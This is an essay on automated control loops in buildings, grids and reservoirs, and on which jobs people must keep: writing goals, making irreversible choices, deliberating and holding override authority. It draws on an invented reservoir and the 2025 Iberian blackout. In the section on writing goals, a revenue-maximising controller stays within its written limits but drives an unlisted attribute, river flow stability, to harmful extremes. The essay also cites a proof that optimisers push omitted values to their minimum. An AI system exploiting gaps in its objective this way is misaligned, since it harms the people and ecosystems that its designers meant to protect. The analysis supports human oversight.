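# What People Must Still Do When Automated Systems Control the Physical Environment: Goals, Irreversible Decisions, Deliberation and Override

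## What an automated environmental loop is, and what it leaves to people

Automatic control is the use of machines to keep a physical quantity near a chosen value without a person working the valves, gates or switches. It heats houses, cools data centres, keeps canals at a steady depth, and matches the output of power stations to demand second by second. An *environmental loop* is an automatic control system that acts on its physical surroundings. It repeatedly measures them, computes an action and carries it out, without a person taking part in each cycle. The time between one automatic action and the next, called the *cycle time*, is a few seconds in some loops and several hours in others.

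Such a loop still depends on people. Someone chose the temperature or the water level, and someone should be able to stop the machinery when it goes wrong. Since at least 1960, writers on control have argued over which of these jobs must stay with people and how people can do them when the loop runs faster than they can follow.

### How a feedback loop works

The usual teaching example is a gas furnace with a thermostat, which a textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, explains step by step. It is 50°F outside, and at six in the morning the thermostat setting rises from 55°F to 65°F. The new figure is the *setpoint*, the value the loop is meant to hold. A *sensor* in the thermostat measures the room's air temperature. The *controller*, also in the thermostat, compares the measurement with the setpoint and opens the gas valve because the room is too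 cold. The furnace is the *actuator*, the device that can change the surroundings. It puts heat into the house faster than heat leaks out through the walls and roof, so the temperature climbs. The controller shuts the furnace off when the temperature is a little above the setpoint and turns it on again when the house has cooled to a little below it.

The controller needs no information about the weather or about who left a window open, because it corrects the error whatever the cause. The same chapter shows the benefit with a simplified car, in which one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a one per cent slope subtracts 5 mph. A controller that fixes the throttle for 65 mph and does not use the speedometer ends up at 60 mph on that slope. A controller that sets the throttle at ten times the speed error loses only about 0.05 mph to the same slope, because feedback divides the slope's effect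 by 101. However, even on the flat, this second car settles at about 64.4 mph. Increasing the correction shrinks that gap but can make a real system unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because someone has turned the amplifier up too far.

The loop corrects only the measured error. If the thermostat is near a roaring fireplace, a person in the study will be cold even though every component is working. Pearson's chapter also describes a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was ordered to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap, and they got out just before the explosion. The chapter concludes that automatic control is sometimes better than manual, but the story illustrates a problem with instructions at least as well. The worker followed his orders literally, and an automatic loop with a badly placed sensor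 will do the same.

### Fast loops under slow ones

In a house, a person usually supplies the setpoint, but in larger systems a second, slower controller often does, an arrangement called *layered control*. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026) describes this split for heating and cooling. The lower controller adjusts valves, compressors and fans so that the room follows a given temperature. The upper one picks that temperature, using forecasts of energy prices and of what the occupants will want. In the paper's simulated house in Indiana, the permitted range was 16 to 24°C between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. and 19 to 21°C for most of the rest of the day, and the upper controller used this flexibility. With electricity prices that changed through the day, the better of the paper's two controllers saved $2.03 over a summer week compared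 with a fixed thermostat. An ideal controller with perfect forecasts would have saved $2.35.

The lower loop has no information about prices or occupants and tracks whatever number it receives. It therefore carries out the upper layer's bad choices while working as designed, and an engineer who inspects only the lower loop will find nothing wrong. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) extends the scheme to three layers, with decisions about the mission at the top, planning in the middle, and a bottom layer that is typically "simple, fast, and rigid". In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) propose putting an outer loop around every control loop in a spacecraft, so that the outer loop decides what to do and the inner loop does it.

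The electricity grid has some of the clearest layers. All the generators in a connected alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, typically 60 hertz in North America. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees the reliability of that continent's grid, compares frequency to the water level in a utility's tanks, which drops when customers draw more than the pumps supply. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a large power station fails. The spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up energy at once, which slows them. Over the next few seconds, governors on the individual machines stop the frequency from falling further. A central controller then changes the generators' setpoints, over tens of seconds to minutes, to bring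 the frequency back. After that, a calculation called economic dispatch reschedules the generators to balance the load cheaply; *A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) puts this layer's timescale at quarter-hours. Because the layers work at such different speeds, engineers can design each slow controller as if the faster one beneath it had already settled.

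The central frequency controller samples its data every few seconds. NERC's *Balancing Authority Control*, a binding standard, limits the scan interval to six seconds. Buildings are slower because air, walls and floors take time to warm, and Dierking and colleagues ran their house in five-minute steps. River and lake gates are slower still. The traditional rule for a regulated lake sets the release once a day, and Cestari, Castelletti and Formentin (2022), in *Hourly operation of a regulated lake via Model Predictive Control*, simulated an hourly automatic policy for Lake Como in Italy. *Mixed-Integer Path-Stable Optimisation, with Applications in Model-Predictive Control of Water Systems* (2020) uses a four-hour control step in a simulated river with adjustable weirs. Several of these figures are steps that researchers chose for a model, so they give little more than the order of magnitude.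 A person could approve every movement of a weir that moves once in four hours, but nobody could approve every correction to the grid.

### Wiener's argument about time

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, described the difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), before most of these systems existed. He began by disputing the assumption that people must always be able to correct a machine because they made it. He granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so, and human criticism may then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

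Wiener also argues that human action is itself a feedback loop, so the power to stop a machine is not enough without information about when to stop it. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand up without signals about where the limbs are. An operator who has a working off-switch but learns of events late is in much the same condition. Wiener adds the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. If the boy had needed to look up the charm for stopping it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

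Wiener concludes from these that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to step in before it is complete, they had better be quite sure, before they start it, that the goal they have given it is what they "really desire" and not an imitation.

The full sentence is a conditional, and its last clause, the warning about badly written goals, applies when an action is both fast and irreversible. People then have no chance to correct the action, so the outcome depends entirely on the purpose they wrote beforehand. Less depends on that purpose when the action is slow or can be reversed. If someone sets a thermostat to 85°F by mistake, the furnace responds within seconds, but the next person to come in can turn it down and the house cools. If a project drains a wetland over ten years, the loss may be permanent, but opponents have had ten years to object.

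The bottle factory fits here even though six months is not fast. Its production was too fast because news about sales travelled even more slowly. Wiener makes the general point that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. If "fast" means "faster than the information that reaches the person in charge", the argument covers a lake whose gates are adjusted hourly as well as a power grid.

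Wiener's evidence is thin. He had fables, analogies and some draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. But his conditional depends little on them, because engineers can calculate whether a given loop is too fast and too hard to undo. His remedy is weaker, because nobody who writes goals for managing a river can be "quite sure" of them. That is a reason to work on the other parts of the conditional too, by slowing some actions down, keeping others reversible, and making it possible to interfere efficiently.

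### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent much of his career studying people's day-to-day work with automated systems. He and Hennessy edited *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), the findings of a workshop for the US National Research Council. *Supervisory control*, in their strict sense, means that one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through sensors and actuators. The model is a manager who gives capable staff general directions and gets summaries back. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

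The supervisor's work runs in five steps:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and set subgoals.
2. Instruct: program those plans into the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments to setpoints.
4. Intervene: break into the loop in an emergency, or to start a different task.
5. Learn: use the experience to plan better.

These steps run on different time scales, so the human part of the system has layers, like the machine part. Monitoring and small adjustments form a short inner loop, intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning at long intervals. Other sources divide the steps differently. A companion paper, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), treats discovering that the automation has failed or finished its task as a separate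 step. A later retrospective from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists diagnosis as its own function and describes the proper human role in each setting as still difficult to understand.

Two of the workshop's judgements bear on which jobs should stay with people. The first is that supervisory control systems "can never be completely closed", because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. The second is that people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine circumstances. That was a judgement about the computers of 1984, and a case for human control based on it would weaken as machines improved. One of the reasons Sheridan and Hennessy gave for the second judgement has held up better. Engineers could not quantify the criteria for good control, especially in unusual situations, and a faster or cleverer controller does not supply those criteria.

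More recent writing describes the person's position relative to the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines three positions. With a human *in the loop*, the system takes no action until a person approves it, which suits separate decisions made far apart in time. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts independently while a person receives updates and gives guidance, which suits work where human decisions may come too slowly. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. This suits, for instance, work where regular communication is impossible.

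By definition, an environmental loop runs its own cycle without a person in it. But when loops are layered, whether a person is in the loop depends on which loop is meant. The same grid engineer can be out of the loop for the governors' response in the first seconds, on the loop for the central frequency controller, and in the loop for tomorrow's schedule. Dierking and colleagues mention an arrangement of the last kind for buildings, in which the upper controller computes setpoints once a day and a human operator screens them before they take effect.

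### An invented reservoir and four human jobs

An invented reservoir with automatic gates makes the division of work easier to see. Its figures are as follows.

| Invented reservoir | Figure |
|---|---|
| Surface area | 2 square kilometres |
| Present water level | 98 m |
| Dam crest | 100 m |
| Normal inflow | 40 cubic metres a second |
| Release through the gates | 0 to 200 cubic metres a second |
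| Least release that the fish downstream need | 10 cubic metres a second |
| Release above which the town downstream floods | 150 cubic metres a second |
| Time for released water to reach the town | 6 minutes |
| Cycle time of the controller | 1 minute |

The one-minute cycle is much quicker than the hourly and four-hourly steps in the lake and river models above, but the physics is the same. *Economic zone data-enabled predictive control for connected open water systems* (2025) uses the standard mass balance, in which surface area times the rate of change of the level equals inflow minus outflow. With 40 cubic metres a second coming in and 40 going out, the level stays at 98 m. With the gates shut and the surface area constant, it rises by 1.2 millimetres a minute and takes about 28 hours to reach the crest. Water released at 200 cubic metres a second reaches the town in six minutes. The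 controller acts six more times in those minutes, but no later command can bring back water that has already passed the gates.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, review the idea of *meaningful human control*, which grew out of debates over autonomous weapons. They would have people define the goals and keep the final say over crucial choices. They would also sort decisions by risk, leaving routine ones to the machine and high-risk ones always to a person. But the division of work between people and the controller must also depend on time. A reservoir gate movement that could flood a town is high-risk, yet the controller moves the gates every minute, which leaves a person no time to deliberate over each movement. Wiener's conditional is a fair guide to where time matters, since each part of it points to a job.

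The purpose has to be right before the loop runs, so people must write the goals. If the only instruction is to hold the level at 98 m, then in any storm that brings in more than 150 cubic metres a second, the controller will release water at the same rate and flood the town, while its sensor still reads 98 m. People must therefore give the controller an *objective*, the quantity it tries to maximise or minimise, and *constraints*, the limits it must respect while doing so. They must also name *protected states*, conditions of the world that they have decided the loop must preserve, whatever it would gain by giving them up. Obvious candidates are a dry town, living fish and a dam that does not overflow.

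Irreversible decisions need separate treatment. A decision is *irreversible* if nobody can undo its effects within the time that matters without unacceptable expense or harm. In a long enough storm, the operators may have to choose between flooding the town on purpose and letting water over the crest. The gates allow either course. The argument for leaving that choice to people depends more on someone having to answer for it afterwards than on people being better at hydraulics.

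Criticism has to come while it can still affect the decision. This requires *deliberation*, which means gathering information, hearing disagreement and giving reasons before a decision binds. The town, the farmers and whoever represents the fish can't properly argue in six minutes about how much risk each should carry, so they must do it before the storm, or the design must give them time during it.

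People must be able to interfere efficiently with an automated system. An *override* is a human command that takes precedence over the automatic controller. The apprentice had none to hand, and a charm would have helped little if he had needed his master's permission to use it. *Override authority* is the recognised right, held by a named role, to give an override without asking permission. Liu and Xu make the related point that human control includes responsibility that others can trace.

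These four jobs do not include monitoring, the third of Sheridan's five steps. People will still watch the reservoir, but the town's safety should not depend on an operator checking every cycle. The operator would have sixty seconds for each check, 1,440 times a day, and it is doubtful whether anyone can do that well.

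## When a loop is too fast for a person to supervise

An operator can supervise a controller without checking every cycle, by stepping in only when there is a sign that something has gone wrong. This prevents harm only if the operator can finish intervening before the harm occurs, and some faults cause harm too quickly for any operator to do so.

### The time-to-harm test

The *time to harm* is the time from a fault or a bad action until people lose a protected state, such as a dry town. A person can supervise a loop against a particular fault only if this inequality holds:

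time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect < time to harm

If the left side is larger, the loop is too fast for a person to supervise, at least for that fault. The last item on the left is easy to forget. Even after pressing the correct button, an operator may have to wait for a turbine to start or for water to travel.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar calculation in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), its staff guidance on fires in nuclear power plants. The guidance defines the available time as the period from the cue for an action to the adverse consequences if nobody takes it. It compares this with diagnosis time, which includes making the decision, and implementation time, which includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action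 worked. Measuring from the cue leaves out any period when the fault exists but nobody has noticed. Measuring from the fault is stricter, and probably better for a loop that nobody is watching closely.

The NRC also distinguishes *feasible* actions from *reliable* ones. If a crew succeeds once in three attempts within the available time, the action is feasible but not reliable. Passing the test on paper shows only that an action is feasible.

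Operators in grid control rooms may act within a few minutes when an event is fairly familiar and has alarms, according to the US National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). In a new situation they may need 15 to 30 minutes to assess it and act, while instability can develop in seconds or tens of seconds. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) plans around a similar number. Its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) advises inspectors to expect an automatic response to any fault that needs action within about 30 minutes, so that safety in that period does not depend on an operator. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. The nuclear figures are cautious design assumptions, not measurements of how fast people act. ONR accepts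 that the 30-minute assumption may have limited value at simpler facilities, provided that the licensee can justify dropping it.

The invented reservoir shows how the test works. Its operator needs 15 minutes to respond, the quick end of the range for new situations. If the gates stick shut at the normal inflow, the lake rises 7.2 cm an hour, so the dam has about 28 hours. The water rises 1.8 cm while the operator responds, so this fault doesn't endanger the dam if someone notices it.

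The fish are worse off. They need a release of at least 10 cubic metres a second, but it drops from 40 to zero as soon as the gates shut, and no human response can prevent that. Whether the fish die within a quarter of an hour depends on river conditions, such as how much water stays in the pools.

Now suppose a fault drives the gates fully open, releasing 200 cubic metres a second. The town floods above 150, and the water takes 6 minutes to arrive. If the operator closes the gates after 15 minutes, the last of the flood water reaches the town at minute 21. A quicker operator would shorten the flood but could not prevent it, because closing the gates also takes 6 minutes to affect the town. That is the whole time to harm, with none left to notice, diagnose, decide or act. Even the controller, correcting the fault at its next one-minute cycle, would be too late to keep the town completely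 dry, though it would let through 3,000 cubic metres above the flood threshold instead of 45,000. (These figures ignore the way a short surge flattens as it travels downstream.) To prevent the flood altogether, something has to stop the gates from opening that far.

The time to harm also changes with conditions. If a storm has raised the lake to 5 cm below the dam's crest and the inflow to 150 cubic metres a second, and the gates then stick shut, the water will reach the crest in about 11 minutes instead of 28 hours.

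| Fault in the invented reservoir | At risk | Time to harm | Is a 15-minute response soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates stuck shut, normal inflow | Dam | About 28 hours | Yes |
| Gates stuck shut, normal inflow | Flow for the fish | None | No |
| Gates driven fully open | Town | 6 minutes | No |
| Gates stuck shut, storm, lake nearly full | Dam | About 11 minutes | No |

The controller's cycle time is one minute in every row, so cycle time alone cannot determine whether a loop is too fast for a person to supervise. That depends on what people want to protect, since the same fault can affect a dam slowly but the fish below it immediately.

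### The ironies of automation

The calculation takes the operator's 15 minutes as given, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) offers reasons to think that automating a process makes that number worse. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants, and her paper remains the classic statement of the problem.

She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Mostly they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

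Taking over requires skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and swing around the target. This skill fades without use, as does knowledge of how the plant behaves, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the plant like a beginner. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

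It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has just been called back by an alarm doesn't have that time, and in the reservoir example those minutes would use up the whole response time.

People are bad at watching a system when very little is happening. Bainbridge cites the psychologist N. H. Mackworth's vigilance research, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention in those conditions for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. The reservoir's 28 hours are ample if an alarm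 sounds in the first hour, but they are little use if the level sensor has stuck at 98 m and nobody looks at the water.

Bainbridge also has an objection to monitoring that does not depend on psychology. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should decide which of its outputs to accept.

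That argument holds however alert the operator is, and it gets stronger as computers improve. But an operator who cannot check the controller's calculations can still see that the lake is rising, and judging the controller by its results may be enough when harm is slow to develop.

Operators also take over from automation when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation has probably reduced their skill and given them a sudden rush of work. A good controller can make this harder by compensating for a growing fault, which keeps the readings normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge sums this up as the paradox that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

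Bainbridge's paper contains few numbers, and the experiments she reviews had mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people performed better under manual control when they had a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Being out of the loop therefore does not always leave people worse off. The effect seems to depend on which work the machine takes away and how busy the person would otherwise be. I find the claims about vigilance and about checking a faster computer better supported than the claim that people always perform worse when they take over, and those first two claims are enough to rule out constant human monitoring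 as the main protection.

Bainbridge's advice to designers depends on how quickly a failure develops. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. For somewhat faster failures, heavily practised responses may give the operator more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

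### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about a minute and a half. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind caused by excess voltage. Power took 16 hours to return in some areas of Spain.

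Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that producing reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Operators can counter this by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations can adjust how much they absorb continuously and automatically.

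In Spain, people switched the shunt reactors by hand. Regulations required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, so they absorbed less reactive power whenever they generated less real power, regardless of the voltage. Bialek notes that only ten conventional plants were providing automatic voltage control that day, and that few of them were in the south.

The last half hour began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing up and down across the grid. One episode ran from 12:03 to 12:08, and Bialek attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. Another, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a well-known pattern in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe. The operators reconnected transmission lines and reduced exports to France, as their protocol prescribed. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because each line was more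 lightly loaded. The operators had also disconnected some reactors because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Digital Substation give the times of the events that followed.

| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage starts rising at many points |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
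| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77 to 78 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |
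| 12:33:29 | 89 | Full blackout |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. The legal blog gruizlegal (2026), in *Informe final sobre el apagón*, reports the panel's finding that Spanish voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for only 16 seconds. The official incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the grid collapsed before that threshold was reached.

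At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E reports that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching needed processing time. They had 57 seconds from the first rise in voltage to the Granada trip, and 79 seconds to the loss of synchronism. Grid operators need a few minutes to respond even to a familiar event, which is longer than they had.

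The operators were probably held up by working out what to switch and what would happen afterwards, which takes longer than the switching itself. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US electricity research institute, describes a ten-minute stretch that day in which operators switched out 17 reactors, switched in 5 lines and changed 2 settings on the direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. Control rooms typically have programs that simulate the effects of switching, but EPRI points out that these tend to rerun every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. After a burst of switching, their latest results are out of date.

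All this is good evidence for automating the reactors, which the panel recommends. France already has automatic switching on about half of its comparable equipment, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. Miguel de Simón Martín, an engineer at the University of León, told Science Media Centre Spain that the Spanish events moved much faster than any manual response could.

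It is less clear that automatic reactors alone would have prevented the blackout in Spain. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which is a slightly different claim. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that such static equipment could not make up for generators that failed to provide continuous voltage control. Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the generators. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own generators, paid for the EPRI review, which focuses on the grid operator's decisions. The panel lists both the manual reactors and the generators' poor voltage control among the causes.

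Automation also did much of the damage. Automatic protection disconnected the plants, and at least ten of those trips broke the applicable rules, according to Digital Substation. Some equipment tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the grid's frequency falls, worked as designed but failed because it was designed for a shortage of generation. Bialek explains that cutting off customers reduced the flow on the lines and pushed the voltage even higher. Wiener's warning about purposes fixed in advance applies here, since each device did what its engineers had set it to do, and the combined result was a blackout. By the time of the Granada trip, no person could have stopped the cascade. Spain needed automatic equipment that responded to voltage, but much of what it had protected individual plants or responded to falling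 frequency.

### Training, better displays and AI assistants

One reply is that the people were badly equipped, and that better training and tools would let them supervise fast systems. This is partly right. EPRI found no common European standard for training and certifying grid operators, and some grid companies rely entirely on learning on the job. Many training simulators cannot reproduce how modern grids behave. Practice would help operators diagnose problems and decide faster, and might help them carry out feasible actions reliably.

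However, practice has limits. Bainbridge observed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies, which take time to apply. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little experience of problems. The nuclear industry has international standards for its simulators, but its regulators still prefer not to rely on operators in the first half hour after a fault. ONR explains that European reactor regulators allow earlier human action if the plant can justify it and crews regularly practise it in a full simulator. Training can therefore make it possible to rely on people some minutes earlier, but it cannot cut a response from minutes to seconds or shorten the time water takes to travel.

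Displays help operators notice problems. pv magazine reports that Spanish operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying. Such a display might have warned them during the morning, when there was still time to act. In the final 90 seconds, it would only have shown them the collapse more clearly. Bainbridge asks why, if a computer can work out the correct values, it shouldn't also do the monitoring and raise the alarm.

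An AI assistant could go further by diagnosing the fault and recommending an action. In the invented storm, where the dam has 11 minutes, an assistant that cut the operator's response from 15 minutes to 8 would save the dam. There must be many real faults that leave enough time for an operator with an assistant but not for one without.

Checking a computer's advice takes the operator time and effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. That is one old result about much weaker computers, and a good modern assistant might well do better. But an operator who carries out the advice without checking it is only acting as a slow switch, and as Bainbridge remarked, the computer could operate a more reliable one directly. A more capable assistant gives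 its advice sooner, but the operator still needs about as long to read it, weigh it and act, which is too long for the fastest faults.

People can do more when they start earlier. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltage in south-western Spain rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and exceeded its limit, according to EPRI. On 27 April, planners were relying on two generators in the south-west to control voltage the next day. One became unavailable that night, and the grid operator scheduled no replacement. The operator asked for more thermal plants during the oscillations on 28 April, but according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), the quickest one available needed about 90 minutes to warm up and began doing so only minutes before the collapse. A request the night before would have left enough time for the plant to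 warm up.

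## Writing the goals

The instructions people give a fast control loop in advance are useful only if they are exact, but people find it hard to write down exactly what they want from a building or a river.

### From a wish to a formula

The people around the invented reservoir might all agree on a wish, such as "make good use of the water and keep the valley safe". No controller can act on that, because it doesn't specify anything to measure. A setpoint, such as 98 m, is exact but covers only the water level. An objective, such as maximizing hydropower revenue, leaves the controller to work out which releases achieve it. A constraint, such as the minimum flow of 10 cubic metres a second for the fish, rules out some releases.

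A higher score on an objective is always better, while a constraint only has to be met. A release of 10 satisfies the fish limit just as well as a release of 40, so nothing leads the controller to release more than the minimum for the fish unless that also helps its objective.

Engineers combine objectives and constraints in a standard form. The controller looks N steps ahead and chooses the actions u₀ to u_N−1 that

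minimise cost(x₀, u₀) + cost(x₁, u₁) + … + cost(x_N−1, u_N−1)

subject to

- x_k+1 = f(x_k, u_k), the physics of the system
- u_min ≤ u_k ≤ u_max, the limits on actions
- g(x_k) ≤ 0, the limits on the state of the world

For the reservoir, x is the water level, u is the release, and f is the mass balance between inflow and outflow. To maximise revenue, the engineer sets the cost to negative revenue. Many controllers carry out only the first planned action, then measure and solve the problem again. A *learning controller* solves the same problem but estimates the effects of its actions from data, rather than calculating them from an engineer's equations as a conventional controller does.

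Limits on actions are easier to guarantee than limits on the state of the world. A controller can always limit the release to 150 cubic metres a second, but it can keep the lake below the crest only if its forecast of the inflow is good enough.

Designers can also write a limit into the objective as a penalty. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the cooling units of a working data centre. Their controller learns to maximise a score that falls with the cube of each fan's speed. The score also falls by a multiple of ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)) for each temperature sensor, where T is the reading and ρ is the safety threshold. The logarithm is 0.31 at one degree below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 1.31 at one degree above it. Because the penalty has no sudden jump, a large enough saving in fan power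 could in principle outweigh a degree of overheating. The weights chosen by the designers determine how large that saving must be.

To set a penalty for breaking a limit, people must decide what gain would justify breaking it, and they may not know. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, wanted such figures for two commercial sites but found them very hard to elicit, so they wrote the limits as constraints instead.

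### What the goal leaves out

Suppose that the reservoir's water drives turbines on its way out, and the owner instructs the controller to maximise hydropower revenue within two limits. The release must stay between 10 and 150 cubic metres a second, and the lake must stay below the crest. Electricity is dearer for about five hours a day. The controller saves water for those hours, and this table compares the result with a steady release. (It ignores the small effect of the lake's level on the energy in each cubic metre.)

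| Invented reservoir, one day | Steady release | Revenue-maximising release |
|---|---|---|
| Release, cubic metres a second | 40 all day | 150 for 5.1 hours, 10 for 18.9 hours |
| Water used | 3.46 million cubic metres | 3.46 million cubic metres |
| Movement of the lake's level | None | About 1 m |
| Revenue if the peak price is double | 100 | 149 |
| Revenue if the peak price is 1 per cent higher | 100 | 100.6 |
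| Limits broken | None | None |

The river's flow now changes fifteenfold within minutes, twice a day. A sudden rise can wash young fish away, and a sudden fall can strand them on the banks. The controller has stayed within every limit, yet the river is still damaged because the people who wrote the limits considered how high and low the flow could go but not how quickly it could change.

In the row with the 1 per cent price difference, the controller swings just as far as it does when the price doubles, for only 0.6 per cent more revenue. A human operator would hardly work the gates twice a day for that. The controller's formula includes no penalty for the swing, so any gain sends it to both limits.

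Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a machine's objective includes only some of them. If the machine's optimisation settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, people end up worse off than they began if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

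The theorem holds even when the machine misunderstands nothing, but it assumes that the machine keeps optimising until there is nothing left to gain. A real controller with a narrow range of permitted actions may stop well short of that. The theorem also assumes that the omitted attribute competes with the objective. In the reservoir, steady flow competes with revenue only because prices vary. At a flat price, varying the flow would earn nothing extra. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which attributes will suffer than to how much they will suffer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should keep revising an objective as they see its results.

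The obvious fix for the reservoir is to limit how fast its release can change. Luo and colleagues had a similar rule that chillers, the machines that cool a building's water, could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose the reservoir's release may change by at most 1 cubic metre a second each minute. Going from 10 to 150 then takes 140 minutes, which gives the fish some time to move. But if a storm suddenly brings in 150 cubic metres a second while the gates are releasing only 10, the lake rises by 29 cm before the release catches up. If the water was already within 29 cm of the crest, it flows over the dam. The rule therefore needs an exception, and someone has to decide whether the limit on the rate of change or the limit on the lake's level takes priority.

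Conflicts like this also occurred in practice. The building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they could not list every unacceptable situation in advance. After many discussions, the controller's list had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Sometimes these conflicted and left no permitted action, so control returned to the conventional system. At other times the written limits forbade things the conventional system had already been doing. The engineers and managers had to revise the list together during the trials.

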